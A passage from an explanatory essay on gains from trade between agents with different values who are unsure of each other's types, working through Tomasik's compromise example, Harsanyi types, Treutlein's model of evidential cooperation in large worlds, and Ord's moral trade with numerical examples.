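# Gains from trade between agents who differ in values and are unsure of each other's types

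## What types, compromise and gains from trade mean

Two agents who want different things can often both do better if each serves the other's aims a little than if each serves only its own. Economists call this improvement gains from trade. The term comes from the exchange of goods, where people swap what they value less for what they value more, but the same reasoning applies to agents who disagree about how the world should be. Game theorists and philosophers have studied when such agents gain from a compromise, how much they gain, and what happens when neither is sure what the other wants.

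Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, begins with two factions racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, which in his example would let the winner impose its values on the whole future. The deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, suffering included. The animal welfarists want far less suffering in the wild, even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of winning. If each scores victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the contest has an expected value of 50 for each.

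Suppose they strike a deal instead. The welfarists remove 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They also keep some of everything to preserve diversity. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this about 60 per cent as good as winning outright. Each side then gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

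Tomasik chose these numbers for illustration. The extra ten points arise because the two sides care most about different animals, so one plan can give each side much of what it values most. If the ecologists had cared equally about every beetle and every elephant, removing 60 per cent would have left them with 40, and they would have preferred to fight. Tomasik also describes agents for whom no even split is good enough. An agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size would prefer a 50 per cent chance of getting all the matter in reach, M, to getting half of it for certain, because the gamble is worth M²/2 and the certain half is worth only M²/4. He thinks such agents are rare.

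### Utility and its arbitrary scale

The 50 in this example is an expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, here 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0. Utilities represent only an agent's preferences among gambles, so the same preferences can be represented by different numbers. If a function u describes an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b, for any positive number a and any number b. The ecologists could score defeat at 200 and victory at 1,200. The fight would then be worth 700 and the deal 800, and they would still take the deal.

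Each side picks its own scale, so the ecologists' 60 and the welfarists' 60 do not show that the two are equally content, and the sum of 120 has no meaning. Percentage gains depend on what counts as zero. The same deal can be a gain of a fifth on one scale, from 50 to 60, and a gain of a seventh on another, from 700 to 800. Comparisons with gambles stay the same on every scale. To each faction, the compromise is exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of winning outright.

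### Feasible outcomes, the frontier and the default

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example in which Alice has 10 units of a resource, Bob has 5, and each can spend units on either person's aims. Alice gets one point of utility for every unit that anyone spends on her aims. Bob's aims have diminishing returns. He gets √(2x) points when one person spends x units on them, and the points from the two spenders are added together. The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that Alice's and Bob's choices can produce.

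If each spends only on their own aims, Alice has 10 points and Bob has √10, or about 3.16. If Alice instead puts one unit into Bob's aims and Bob puts two into hers, Alice rises to 11 and Bob to about 3.86. Both are better off, but Bob could still gain more without Alice losing anything. If Alice gives two units and Bob gives three, Alice still has 11 and Bob has 4. From there, neither can gain unless the other loses. The outcomes with that property make up the Pareto frontier.

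An agent compares a proposed deal with what it would get otherwise, so an outcome can be on the frontier and still be unacceptable to one side. In Tomasik's contest, outright victory for the ecologists is on the frontier because any change would make them worse off, but the welfarists would never agree to it. The default, written α, is what agents do without a deal, and the payoffs they receive if they reach no compromise form the disagreement point. In Tomasik's case, the default is the fight and the disagreement point is 50 for each side. The compromise, written β, is what agents do under a deal. An agent's gains from trade are its expected utility under β minus its expected utility under α, which comes to ten points for each faction in this case.

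The philosopher Toby Ord uses "moral trade" to mean trade that differences between people's moral views make possible. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two colleagues who are each about to give $1,000 to a campaign, one for gun control and the other against it. An onlooker points out that the gifts will roughly cancel out and that both colleagues think well of the charity Oxfam, so they agree to send it $2,000 instead. They still oppose each other on gun control, but they can trade because their original gifts would largely be wasted and they both value something else.

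The default also determines how much each side gets. If the ecologists had an 80 per cent chance of winning, they would reject the deal worth 60 that they accepted at even odds. Tomasik accepts that such compromises depend on each side's power, whatever people think is fair.

### Types and beliefs

So far, everyone has known what everyone else wants. The economist John Harsanyi worked out how to reason when they don't. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considers two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs or financial reserves. What the first firm should charge depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs. It also depends on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs and about the first firm's beliefs, and so on without end. Harsanyi thought this regress was the main reason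 game theorists had made so little progress with such situations.

His solution was to replace the game with a strategically equivalent one. Before anyone moves, a lottery fixes each firm's costs, its reserves and how much it knows about its rival. Both firms know the odds of the lottery, but each sees only its own result. We can also think of each player as drawn at random from a population of possible players of different "types", where each player learns its own type but generally not its opponent's. The regress is then no longer a problem, because every belief, including beliefs about beliefs, follows from the same set of odds.

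An agent's type here is everything private about it that matters to the deal, namely its values and what it can do for each set of values. The prior p(t) is the probability that an agent has type t before anyone learns a type. After learning that its own type is t, an agent assigns posterior probability p(t'|t) to each other agent having type t'.

An agent's posterior belief about the other's type can differ substantially from the prior. Suppose each of two agents is either an ecologist or a welfarist. The lottery makes both of them ecologists with probability 3/8, both welfarists with probability 3/8, and one of each with probability 1/4, split evenly between the two ways that can happen. The prior probability that a given agent is an ecologist is 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. But an agent who learns that it is an ecologist believes the other is one too with probability (3/8)/(1/2) = 3/4. This is its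 own-type belief, p(t|t), written as p in examples with two types. The belief in the other type is q = 1 − p, here 1/4. If the lottery had picked the two agents' types independently with the same prior, p would have been 1/2. An agent who knows its own type uses its posterior to evaluate a deal, so an ecologist in the correlated lottery expects a welfarist partner with probability 1/4 rather than 1/2.

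Harsanyi's device relies on the strong assumption that everyone's beliefs derive from one lottery whose odds everyone knows. Harsanyi also extended the theory to players whose beliefs do not derive from such a lottery. Treutlein builds on the device and keeps the assumption, but warns that without it the gains could shrink further or the whole analysis could break down.

### Three doubts and three settings

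"Uncertainty about other agents" can mean several things. An agent may doubt that anyone with different values exists. It may know that it has a partner but not what the partner values, much as Harsanyi's firms do not know each other's costs. Or it may know the partner's values but be unsure whether the partner will do its part. Victoria and Paul, two friends in another of Ord's cases, face only this last kind of uncertainty. She will give 1 per cent of her income to fight global poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Either can end the arrangement at any time, and they trust each other enough to ask only once a year how it is going.

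These doubts need different remedies. Inspections help an agent who fears that its partner might cheat, but not one who suspects that it has no partner. Both doubts can still have the same effect on a calculation of expected gains. Treutlein splits each type into agents who will cooperate and agents who will not, and argues that when there are very many agents, doubt about cooperation only shifts the relative weight of the types. Suppose an agent believes that half of the others share its type, and that everyone of its own type will cooperate but only half of the other type will. The cooperators of each type then make up 1/2 and 1/4 of the population, so the agent can reason as if it believed that 2/3 of the others shared its type, instead of 1/2. A low q in a model may therefore represent a belief that the other type is rare or that it is unreliable.

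How much each doubt matters also depends on how the agents deal with one another. In the simplest setting they can sign a binding contract, so nobody has to worry about cheating. If everyone accepts the terms, everyone carries them out, and if anyone refuses, all fall back on the default.

Negotiation is harder when each side may lie about its values, even if the final contract is binding. Tomasik's deal works because the welfarists know which animals the ecologists would miss least. Ecologists who understood this might exaggerate how much they value termites and demand something in return for giving them up. The welfarists would have reasons to exaggerate too. If both sides bluff, they may accept a poor deal or fail to reach a good one.

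The strangest case is cooperation between agents who never meet. For example, two copies of a computer program might play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The copies cannot affect each other, but they run the same code, so if one cooperates, the other almost certainly does too. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action it would be happiest to learn it had chosen, so each copy should cooperate.

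Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) extends this reasoning to agents in parts of the universe too far apart for any signal to pass between them. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who reason much as humans do but have different values. When an agent gives some weight to the others' values, it gains evidence that they give some weight to its own. The agents cannot sign agreements, ask each other questions or check what others do, so all three doubts arise together. Treutlein models ECL as a bargaining problem while acknowledging that no one in it bargains. He does so partly because the agents still have to settle on one compromise out of many, and similar agents may well arrive at the same simple rule for choosing it.

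### Where the ideas come from

The theory of bargaining under incomplete information and the study of compromise between value systems developed separately. Harsanyi introduced types in 1967, and *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (Harsanyi and Selten, 1972) extended John Nash's theory of bargaining to players who lack full information about each other. Compromise between whole value systems came up much later, among people with ethical concerns, in Tomasik's 2013 essay and Ord's 2015 article. In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld argued for cooperation between agents who never meet. He used a simple calculation to show that it was plausible, but did not model separate players and their beliefs. *Acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2017), a series of posts, covers deals between agents with no causal contact, using a toy model in which they are not even sure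 that the others exist. Treutlein wrote the first version of his report in 2018 and published a heavily revised one in 2023. He combines the two lines of work by applying Harsanyi's types and a version of Harsanyi and Selten's bargaining solution to Oesterheld's problem.

People who accept these definitions can still disagree about how much trade to expect. One view is that compromise is usually worthwhile, because most agents with different values can help each other while giving up little, and have reason to believe that such partners exist. A second view is that agents whose decisions are evidence about one another mostly share the same values, so own-type belief is close to 1 and there is little to trade. A third view is that private values are the obstacle, because an agent that can gain by misstating what it wants will often do so, which prevents some trades that both sides would welcome.

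## How an agent's expected utility divides into what it produces and what others produce

An agent gets part of what it wants from its own actions and the rest from what everyone else does. A compromise changes both parts, so we need to know how large each one is before we can tell whether the agent gains. Treutlein gives a formula for this. Suppose n agents follow a plan α that assigns one action to each type. An agent of type t then has expected utility

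EU_t(α) = u_{t,t}(α_t) + (n − 1) Σ p(t'|t) u_{t',t}(α_{t'})

Here α_t is the action that the plan assigns to type t, and u_{t',t} is the utility that one agent of type t' produces for one agent of type t. The sum runs over every type t', including t itself. The agent's self-produced utility is u_{t,t}(α_t), and everything after the plus sign is other-produced utility.

Suppose each of five agents is either an ecologist or a welfarist, and an ecologist believes that each of the other four is an ecologist with probability 3/4. On any ecologist's own utility scale, an ecologist's actions produce 8 units and a welfarist's actions produce 4. The ecologist's expected utility is then 8 + 4 × (3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 4) = 36. It produces 8 of this itself and expects 24 from other ecologists and 4 from welfarists.

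### Deriving the formula

Without simplifying assumptions, the agent would have to go through every combination of types the others might have. For each combination, it would work out what all n agents would do, decide how good the result is, and multiply that value by the combination's probability. With two types, ten other agents give 1,024 combinations, and a hundred give about 10³⁰.

Treutlein simplifies this with two assumptions. The first is additive separability, which means that an agent's utility is a sum of contributions, one from each agent's actions. Agent j's contribution to agent i's utility depends only on j's action. In symbols, u_i(a) = Σ u_{i,j}(a_j), where a_j is j's action and the sum runs over all agents j, including i.

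The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the parts are correlated. So the agent only needs the probability that each other agent has each type, and it can ignore correlations between their types. If one agent thinks its nine partners are equally likely to be all ecologists or all welfarists, and another thinks a separate fair coin toss determined each partner's type, the first faces a much wider spread of outcomes, but both have the same expected utility. The formula then has one term for what the agent produces and one for each of the n − 1 others. The agent's own term includes no probability because the agent knows its own type.

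The second assumption is anonymity, which means that nothing depends on an agent's identity beyond its type. Treutlein applies it to utilities, beliefs and plans. Any agent of type t' who takes a given action produces the same utility for any agent of type t. The prior stays the same if two agents swap types, so p(t'|t) is the same for every pair of agents. The plan gives the same action to all agents of the same type. The n − 1 terms for the other agents are therefore identical, so we can write the term once and multiply it by n − 1.

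Anonymity still allows types to be correlated. An agent may think that everyone else probably shares its values, as long as it considers this equally likely for each of them. If it knew more about some partners than others, its utility would still divide into what it produces and what others produce, but each partner would need a separate term. That would be the right way to treat Ord's friends Victoria and Paul, since Victoria has reasons to trust Paul that she lacks for a stranger.

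We can also infer the likely default from the derivation. An agent's own action affects only the part of its utility that it produces itself, so if it takes everyone else's choices as given, it will do whatever produces the most utility for its own type. Treutlein proves that these choices form essentially the only Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning a set of choices from which no agent would want to deviate alone, given its beliefs. With this as the default α, no compromise can increase what a type produces for its own members, so any gain has to come from other types.

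### What happens as the number of agents grows

An agent's expected utility is the utility it produces itself plus n − 1 times the average contribution of another agent. Suppose that everyone follows the default, that other types' actions are worth nothing to the agent, and that its own-type belief is 1/2. The agent then produces two thirds of its expected utility itself when there are two agents, a sixth when there are eleven, and about two millionths when there are a million.

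Treutlein gives an example with three agents, each of which can produce x units for its own type and y for the other type, as long as x² + y² is at most 1. Each agent is equally likely to be either type, independently of the others. An agent knows its own type, so it expects an average of two of the three agents, including itself, to share its values. By default, everyone sets x = 1 and y = 0, so each agent's expected utility is 2.

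Treutlein uses the case to show which outcomes are feasible, but the formula also gives the gain. The best plan that treats both types alike has x at about 0.89 and y at about 0.45. Each agent then expects 2 × 0.89 + 0.45, or about 2.24, which is 12 per cent more than under the default. With the same options and beliefs about each other, the gain from the best such plan is 5 per cent for two agents and 30 per cent for eleven, and it approaches 41 per cent as the number grows. The gain is lower in small groups because each agent is certain of its own type, which gives its own values more weight in the total. This effect fades as more agents join.

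When an agent in a large population compromises, most of the utility it gives up is what others of its type would have produced. The plan assigns an action to a whole type, so if this agent diverts effort to someone else's aims, so do all the others who share its values. The agent's own sacrifice is a tiny part of its expected utility, but it had been relying on those others. The ecologist in the five-agent example expected 24 of its 36 units from other ecologists.

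A binding contract would impose this loss directly. The same loss arises in the evidential cooperation that Oesterheld proposed in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), because the similar agents whose choices correlate with this agent's include those that share its values.

### A test for gains from trade

To find out whether a compromise β benefits type t, we subtract its expected utility under α from its expected utility under β. Putting other types on the left and type t on the right, and dividing by n − 1, type t does at least as well under the compromise if

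Σ p(t'|t) [u_{t',t}(β) − u_{t',t}(α)] ≥ (p(t|t) + 1/(n − 1)) [u_{t,t}(α) − u_{t,t}(β)]

where the sum now runs only over types other than t. The number of agents appears only in the fraction 1/(n − 1), which represents the agent's own sacrifice. As n grows, this fraction goes to zero and leaves the test for large populations:

Σ p(t'|t) [u_{t',t}(β) − u_{t',t}(α)] ≥ p(t|t) [u_{t,t}(α) − u_{t,t}(β)]

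On the left is what the agent expects to gain because other types compromise. On the right is what it expects to lose because its own type does. If the two sides are equal, the agent breaks even. (Treutlein's summary has the signs on the left reversed, but a proof later in his report has the correct order, with the letters α and β exchanged.)

If an agent is certain that everyone shares its type, it expects no gain from other types' compromises, so no compromise can benefit it. If it gives some type zero probability, that type's compromise adds nothing to its expected utility. Otherwise, the expected gain from a type's compromise is the probability of that type multiplied by the utility its compromise would add. A type with a 10 per cent probability whose compromise adds 10 units therefore counts for as much as a type with a 50 per cent probability whose compromise adds 2. An agent can be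 a poor trading partner either because others think its type is rare or because it can do little for them.

The contributions can also be negative, as when Ord's two colleagues give to opposing campaigns on gun control. Suppose a gift to an agent's own campaign is worth 1 to it, a gift to the opposing campaign is worth −1, and a gift to Oxfam is worth v, which is less than 1. There are only two agents and they know that they disagree, so p(t|t) is 0 and 1/(n − 1) is 1. Each colleague loses 1 − v by redirecting its own gift to Oxfam and gains 1 + v when the other does the same, because a gift worth v to it replaces one worth −1. The test is then 1 + v ≥ 1 − v, which holds whenever v is positive. The deal raises the total value of the two gifts to each colleague from 0 to 2v.

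### A dilemma with two types

Treutlein applies the formula to a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each agent has one of two types. An agent who cooperates produces 2 units for every agent, whatever its type. An agent who defects produces 3 units for every agent of its own type and 0 for every agent of the other type. All combinations of types are equally likely, so p = 1/2.

With two agents, universal cooperation gives each agent 2 + 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 2 = 4. Universal defection gives each agent 3 + 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 0 = 4.5, so both are better off if both defect. With n agents, universal cooperation gives each agent 2n and universal defection gives each agent 3 + 1.5(n − 1).

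| Number of agents | All cooperate | All defect | Gain from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| 101 | 202 | 153 | 49 |

A group of three agents breaks even, and a group of four gains. Treutlein gives the figures 22 and 18 for "10 players", but they are for the agent and ten others, eleven in total. With ten agents in total, the figures would be 20 and 16.5.

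The table compares a world in which everyone cooperates with one in which nobody does. Each type would do even better if it defected while the other type cooperated. With eleven agents, each agent of the defecting type would then get 28, and each agent of the cooperating type only 12. A binding contract prevents such one-sided defection. Without one, an agent has to consider how its choice changes the probability that the other type cooperates. Suppose agents of the same type always act alike. Cooperating is then worth 12 plus 10 times the probability that the other type cooperates if the agent cooperates, and defecting is worth 18 plus 10 times the probability that the other type cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the probability by at least 60 percentage points. With two agents, no correlation is strong enough, because cooperating gives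 at most 4 and defecting at least 4.5.

#### Changing the own-type belief

Treutlein keeps p at 1/2 in this example. The calculations in the rest of this part extend his example and do not appear in his report.

When everyone cooperates, each other agent produces 2 units for the agent, whatever its type. When everyone defects, each other agent produces 3 if it shares the agent's type and nothing otherwise, which is 3p on average. In a large population, where the agent's own contribution hardly matters, cooperation is better for the agent only if 3p < 2, or p < 2/3. The test for gains gives the same threshold, because cooperation by other types adds 2(1 − p), cooperation by the agent's own type subtracts p, and the two are equal at p = 2/3.

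In smaller groups the limit is lower, because the agent's own sacrifice still counts. The exact limit is 2/3 − 1/(3(n − 1)), or 1/3 for two agents, 1/2 for three and about 0.63 for eleven. An own-type belief of 3/4, as in the lottery between ecologists and welfarists, exceeds the limit for a group of any size. With that belief, an agent in a large population would expect 2 units from each other agent under cooperation and 2.25 under defection.

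The limit depends on how much a compromise gives the other type relative to what it takes from the agent's own. Suppose that each agent who compromises loses its own type c units and gains the other type b units, each measured on that type's own scale, and that b and c are the same for both types. In a large population, both types gain if the own-type belief p is below b/(b + c). Here b is 2 and c is 1, so the limit is 2/3. If b were nine times c, both types would gain at any p below 0.9. For both to gain at a p of 0.99, b would have to be more than 99 times c. Someone who thinks that agents who decide alike nearly always share values can therefore still expect gains from trade, but only if agents can do a great deal for each other while giving up very little.

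A smaller compromise, in which each type cooperates only some of the time, does not help in this dilemma when both types have an own-type belief of 3/4. Each type benefits only if the other cooperates more than one and a half times as often as it does itself, which cannot be true for both. This all-or-nothing result depends on the agents exchanging utility at a constant rate. With diminishing returns, the gains can shrink gradually instead.

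An own-type belief of 3/4 is less of an obstacle if the agent holds it because its type is common. Suppose that three quarters of a large population belong to type 1, a quarter belong to type 2, and types are independent. Everyone then believes that any other agent has type 1 with probability 3/4. If everyone cooperates, type 1 loses, since it gets 2 per other agent instead of the default 2.25, while type 2 gets 2 instead of 0.75. But if type 2 always cooperates and type 1 cooperates half the time, type 1 gets 2.375 and type 2 gets 1.25, so both are better off than under the default.

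These two types agree on which of them is more common, whereas in the correlated case each type thinks it is the majority, so no exchange rate is acceptable to both. Treutlein describes differing beliefs as a tax on trade, and in the correlated case the tax is high enough to stop trade. A type's rarity changes the terms it can get, but when types are independent, rarity alone does not prevent a deal.

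### Where the split fails

Everything so far assumes that an agent's expected utility is the sum of what each agent produces for it. This is plausible when agents live in places that cannot affect each other and each agent values what happens in one place regardless of what happens elsewhere. It is much less plausible for agents who share a world. In Tomasik's contest between ecologists and welfarists, what each side's effort achieves depends on how hard the other side fights, so the welfarists' expected utility of 50 does not divide into a part from each side.

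#### Diminishing returns across the whole world

Some agents' values violate additivity even if nobody interacts. In the example of Alice and Bob, however, Bob's utility was additively separable, because he got √(2x) points separately from each person who spent x units on his aims. If Bob spends all 5 of his own units on his aims and Alice adds one, her unit is worth √2 (about 1.41) points to him.

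Now suppose that Bob's returns diminish with the total that both people spend on his aims, wherever they spend it. Alice's unit then raises him from √10 to √12, a gain of only about 0.30. We can no longer assign her unit a fixed contribution, because its value depends on what Bob has already done. The deal in which Alice gave two units and Bob gave three had raised Bob from 3.16 to 4. It now lowers him to 2.83, because four units are spent on his aims instead of five. No deal can help them both, since each wants more of the same 15 units. The earlier deal helped them both only because Alice's first unit did more for Bob than his own fifth.

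An agent who wants some good to exist somewhere, but cares less about each further instance of it, may have little use for a trading partner if the universe already contains plenty. Treutlein acknowledges that additive separability excludes such values.

#### Average utilitarians

Average utilitarians, who judge a world by the average welfare of everyone in it, are another exception. Adding a person raises the average if their welfare is above it and lowers the average if their welfare is below it, so the value of the addition depends on everyone else's welfare. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) contrasts this view with several that add up over people. Total utilitarianism sums everyone's welfare. Critical-level utilitarianism first subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare, so adding someone whose welfare is below that amount makes things worse.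 Prioritarianism, which is also additive, gives more weight to improvements for people who are worse off.

Values that are additive over people are not always additive over agents' actions. If two donors help the same person, a prioritarian will value the second gift less because the first has already made that person better off. The two kinds of additivity coincide if each person's welfare depends on only one agent, as it would if the agents lived in separate parts of the universe.

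Tarsney and Thomas show that even average utilitarians can act as if their values were additive. Suppose a choice leaves a background population of N people unaffected, with average welfare w. If the choice affects k other people, whose total welfare is T, including them changes the average by (T − wk)/(N + k). When N is vast, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the best option is the one with the highest T − wk, as in critical-level utilitarianism with w as the critical level.

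In their example, ten billion people have welfare 1. An average utilitarian would rather raise all of them to 2 than create any number of new people with welfare 1.5. This changes if there is also a huge background population with an average welfare of 1. Raising the original ten billion to 2 then adds 10 billion to the measure T − wk, and each new person adds half a unit. The average utilitarian will therefore prefer to create new people if there would be more than 20 billion of them, provided the background population is much larger still.

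Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations are at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population, so additivity is a reasonable approximation for an average utilitarian considering a deal with a few partners. Their argument gives weaker support to the formula in evidential cooperation, the case for which Treutlein developed it, because there an agent evaluates a change in what a vast number of agents do across much of the universe. The unaffected population might then not be much larger than the affected one, and the compromise might change the average welfare that is supposed to serve as a fixed critical level. The approximation would still work if cooperators were responsible for only a small share of all welfare. Even then, the agent would need a view about average welfare elsewhere to judge how much its partners' actions were worth to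 it.

#### As many types as agents

The shortcut for large populations can fail even when additivity holds, because it ignores the agent's own sacrifice on the assumption that many others share its type. Suppose there are 1,001 agents, each independently assigned one of 1,000 equally likely types. An agent expects only one other to share its type, so ignoring its own sacrifice would understate the loss from a compromise by half. With a million agents and the same thousand types, it expects about a thousand others to share its type, and ignoring its own sacrifice would understate the loss by only about 0.1 per cent.

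The full formula still applies in such cases. But if the number of types grows with the number of agents, adding more agents never makes the self-produced part negligible. Treutlein says it is unclear what follows, but suggests that the situation might resemble one with only a few agents and types.

Treutlein also assumes that the number of agents is finite, although he thinks a universe large enough for evidential cooperation is most likely infinite. In an infinite universe, the sum over other agents may have no finite value. He thinks a solution to this general problem in ethics would plausibly leave his conclusions unchanged. He is more concerned that there may be a continuum of value systems, with no two agents wanting exactly the same thing. Grouping similar values might restore a manageable list of types, but he leaves open whether values fall into a small number of groups.

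## The view that compromise pays most agents whose values differ

The case for compromise is easiest to make when agents know each other's types, meaning that each knows what the others want, what they can do and that they will keep to a deal. Tomasik expects two such agents to have something to gain from trade unless their values are polar opposites. This holds even if neither cares about the other, as long as each can help the other with little loss to its own goals.

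### Unequal exchange rates

When an agent puts effort into someone else's aims, it makes less progress on its own. The amount it gives up for each unit of utility it produces for the other is its exchange rate, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution. If one agent gives up less to produce a unit of the other's utility than the other would, both can gain by shifting effort.

In Treutlein's example, Alice has 10 units and gets one point for each unit spent on her aims. Bob has 5 units and gets √(2x) points from each person who spends x units on his aims. One person therefore needs y²/2 units to produce y points for Bob, and each further point takes more units than the last. By default, each spends everything on their own aims, so Alice gets 10 points and Bob gets about 3.16.

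Suppose Bob gives up one of those 3.16 points. This frees about 2.66 of his 5 units, which he spends on Alice. She has done nothing for him so far, so she can replace his lost point with only half a unit. Bob is back where he started and Alice has gained about 2.16 points. If she now spends a little more on him, both are better off.

They can keep trading until each would need to spend the same number of extra units to give Bob one more point, which happens when both spend the same amount on him. If each spends x units on Bob, he has 2√(2x) points and Alice has 15 − 2x.

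| Units spent on Bob | Alice's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|
| Default: 0 by Alice, 5 by Bob | 10 | 3.16 |
| 1.25 by each | 12.5 | 3.16 |
| 1.85 by each | 11.3 | 3.84 |
| 2 by each | 11 | 4 |
| 2.5 by each | 10 | 4.47 |

Alice gets the whole gain if each spends 1.25 units on Bob, and Bob gets it if each spends 2.5. Under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, each spends about 1.85. Bob then spends the other 3.15 of his 5 units on Alice and is still better off than he would be without the trade.

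At that point, either person would need about 1.92 units to produce another point for Bob, so both are acting as if they wanted to maximise Alice's points plus 1.92 times Bob's. The number depends on the scales they use for their points and does not mean that Bob matters more. Treutlein proves more generally that, with additively separable utilities, agents who maximise different weighted sums never reach the frontier if each agent's options have a smooth boundary. For example, if Alice counted each of Bob's points once and Bob counted each of them three times, she would spend half a unit on him and he would spend 4.5 on himself. Alice would end up with 10 points and Bob with 4, although the same 15 units could have given her 10 and him 4.47.

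### Marginal charity

In *Marginal charity*, the economist Robin Hanson (2012) pointed out that a person can help others a little while giving up almost nothing. The person's gain from a choice, such as a price or a quality, usually peaks at a different point from society's gain. At the top of the private curve the slope is zero, so a small step towards the social peak loses the person almost nothing, while society still gains at the full rate. Halving the step cuts society's benefit by about half but the person's loss by about three quarters.

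A reader commenting on the post at Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, offered an example that we can work through. One employer will pay a worker $10. Another will pay up to some amount between $10 and $20, with every amount equally likely, and the worker has to name a wage without knowing that amount. Asking for $15 gives the worker the highest expected wage, $12.50. Asking for $14.50 reduces the expected wage by only 2.5 cents, but it makes the worker more likely to end up with the employer who values the work more, which raises the expected value of the work by about 24 cents. Asking for $14 rather than $15 reduces the expected wage by 10 cents and raises the expected value of the work by 45 cents.

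Hanson was writing about one-sided help, but when two agents each take a small step towards the other's aims, each gives up very little and receives much more. Treutlein uses the idea to explain why trade is so often possible. An agent that has served only its own aims gives up nothing on the margin when it starts to help someone else, if its options form a smooth curve.

The argument depends on whether gains change smoothly. Another commenter objected that a programmer's gain from asking for more pay may keep rising until the employer refuses, and then drop all at once. Bob is in a similar position, because he has put all 5 of his units into his own aims and each unit still does some good there. He would lose about a third of a point by giving Alice his first unit, but they can still trade because Alice needs only 0.005 units to produce the first tenth of a point for him.

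Small favours can also be hard to recognise. The EA Forum's *marginal charity* entry describes a developer who expects a 12-storey building to make the most profit but builds 13 storeys out of moderate altruism. To an outsider, building 13 storeys looks no more altruistic than building 12. If the developer wanted something in return, the other side would have to know that the developer would otherwise have built 12.

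### Where the gains come from

Alice and Bob gain because their returns diminish. Agents like them deal with their most important concerns first, so their last units of effort do little for them. For example, suppose one philanthropist funds clinics in her city and another funds parks in his. If both care about both cities, the first can build a park at home instead of a tenth clinic, and the second a clinic instead of a tenth park. As with Bob, this reason to trade disappears if returns diminish with the total number of clinics or parks across both cities.

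Agents can also gain from differences in ability, even when returns are constant. Suppose an experienced fundraiser who cares about animals can raise $6,000 a month for any cause. A novice who cares about poverty can raise $2,000 a month for poverty, or $3,000 for animals because he knows more animal lovers. If each works for their own cause, animals get $6,000 and the poor get $2,000. If the novice raises money for animals instead, and the experienced fundraiser raises $2,500 of her $6,000 for poverty, animals get $6,500 and the poor get $2,500. Both causes gain, even though she is better at raising money for either. Ord would not count every exchange of this kind as moral trade. If the directors of two charities swap a car for a website redesign, their different needs make the trade possible, whatever their moral views.

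Different priorities are often enough for both parties to gain from compromise. Suppose two parties disagree about two issues. One gives 90 points to getting its way on the first issue and 10 to getting its way on the second, and the other does the reverse. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 50 points. If each gets its way on the issue it cares about most, each gets 90.

*Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, applies this reasoning to the distant future. Most people might be content with a pleasant, recognisable society in the Milky Way, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much welfare as possible. If the utilitarians get all the other reachable galaxies, both sides get almost everything they want. The groups could also differ in how soon they want resources or how much risk they will accept.

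Agents also gain by avoiding conflict. Tomasik considers two evenly matched bull seals competing for a harem of 100 cows. If they split the harem, each gets 50 cows, the same number it would get on average by fighting, and neither gets hurt.

Ord argues that deals to avoid conflict are robust. If one of the colleagues in his gun control case had planned to give $10,000 instead of $1,000, they could still have redirected $1,000 each to Oxfam, and the larger donor could have given the other $9,000 as planned. The deal can also work if both are somewhat overconfident. If each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's, each believes that the two gifts together do as much good as $500 for their own side. They should still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

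### Trade between moral views

Ord's friends Victoria and Paul have different priorities, and each can do what the other wants with little sacrifice, though neither would do it for its own sake. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering, and she used to give about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to such charities. He thinks animals do not matter morally, and he eats meat mainly because it is a bit more convenient.

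When Paul stops eating meat in return for Victoria giving 1 per cent of her income to a cause he cares about, he gives up a small convenience and the cause receives several hundred dollars a year. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering for a modest sum. Neither has to accept any part of the other's moral view.

Ord argues that followers of many moral theories could make such deals. Most consequentialists have an obvious reason to trade, because they care about outcomes and not who causes them. Deontologists will refuse to break their own rules, and may care more about their own conduct than about other people's. But if they avoid meat because farming makes animals suffer, they should see some value in getting others to avoid it too. The case is less obvious for virtue ethicists, since paying someone to act kindly does not make them kind. Ord replies with Aristotle's view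 that people become virtuous by practising virtuous acts, even if they begin for the wrong reasons.

People who share a moral theory can sometimes trade too. In Ord's example, Mary and Susan both believe that people should give special weight to their own families, but they have different families and therefore different aims.

Sometimes no single plan improves on the default for both sides, but a lottery or a side payment does. Ord imagines two people who plan to spend a Sunday afternoon on separate projects, although they would achieve much more by working together. Suppose each person values working alone on their own project at 10, having both people work on it at 24, and joining the other's project at 8. Neither will simply join the other, since 8 is less than 10. But if they toss a coin and both work on the winner's project, each can expect 16. If the same choice comes up every week,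 they can take turns. Alternatively, the person whose project they choose could move some donations to the other's favourite charity, which works even better than a coin toss in Ord's example.

### Compromise across a large universe

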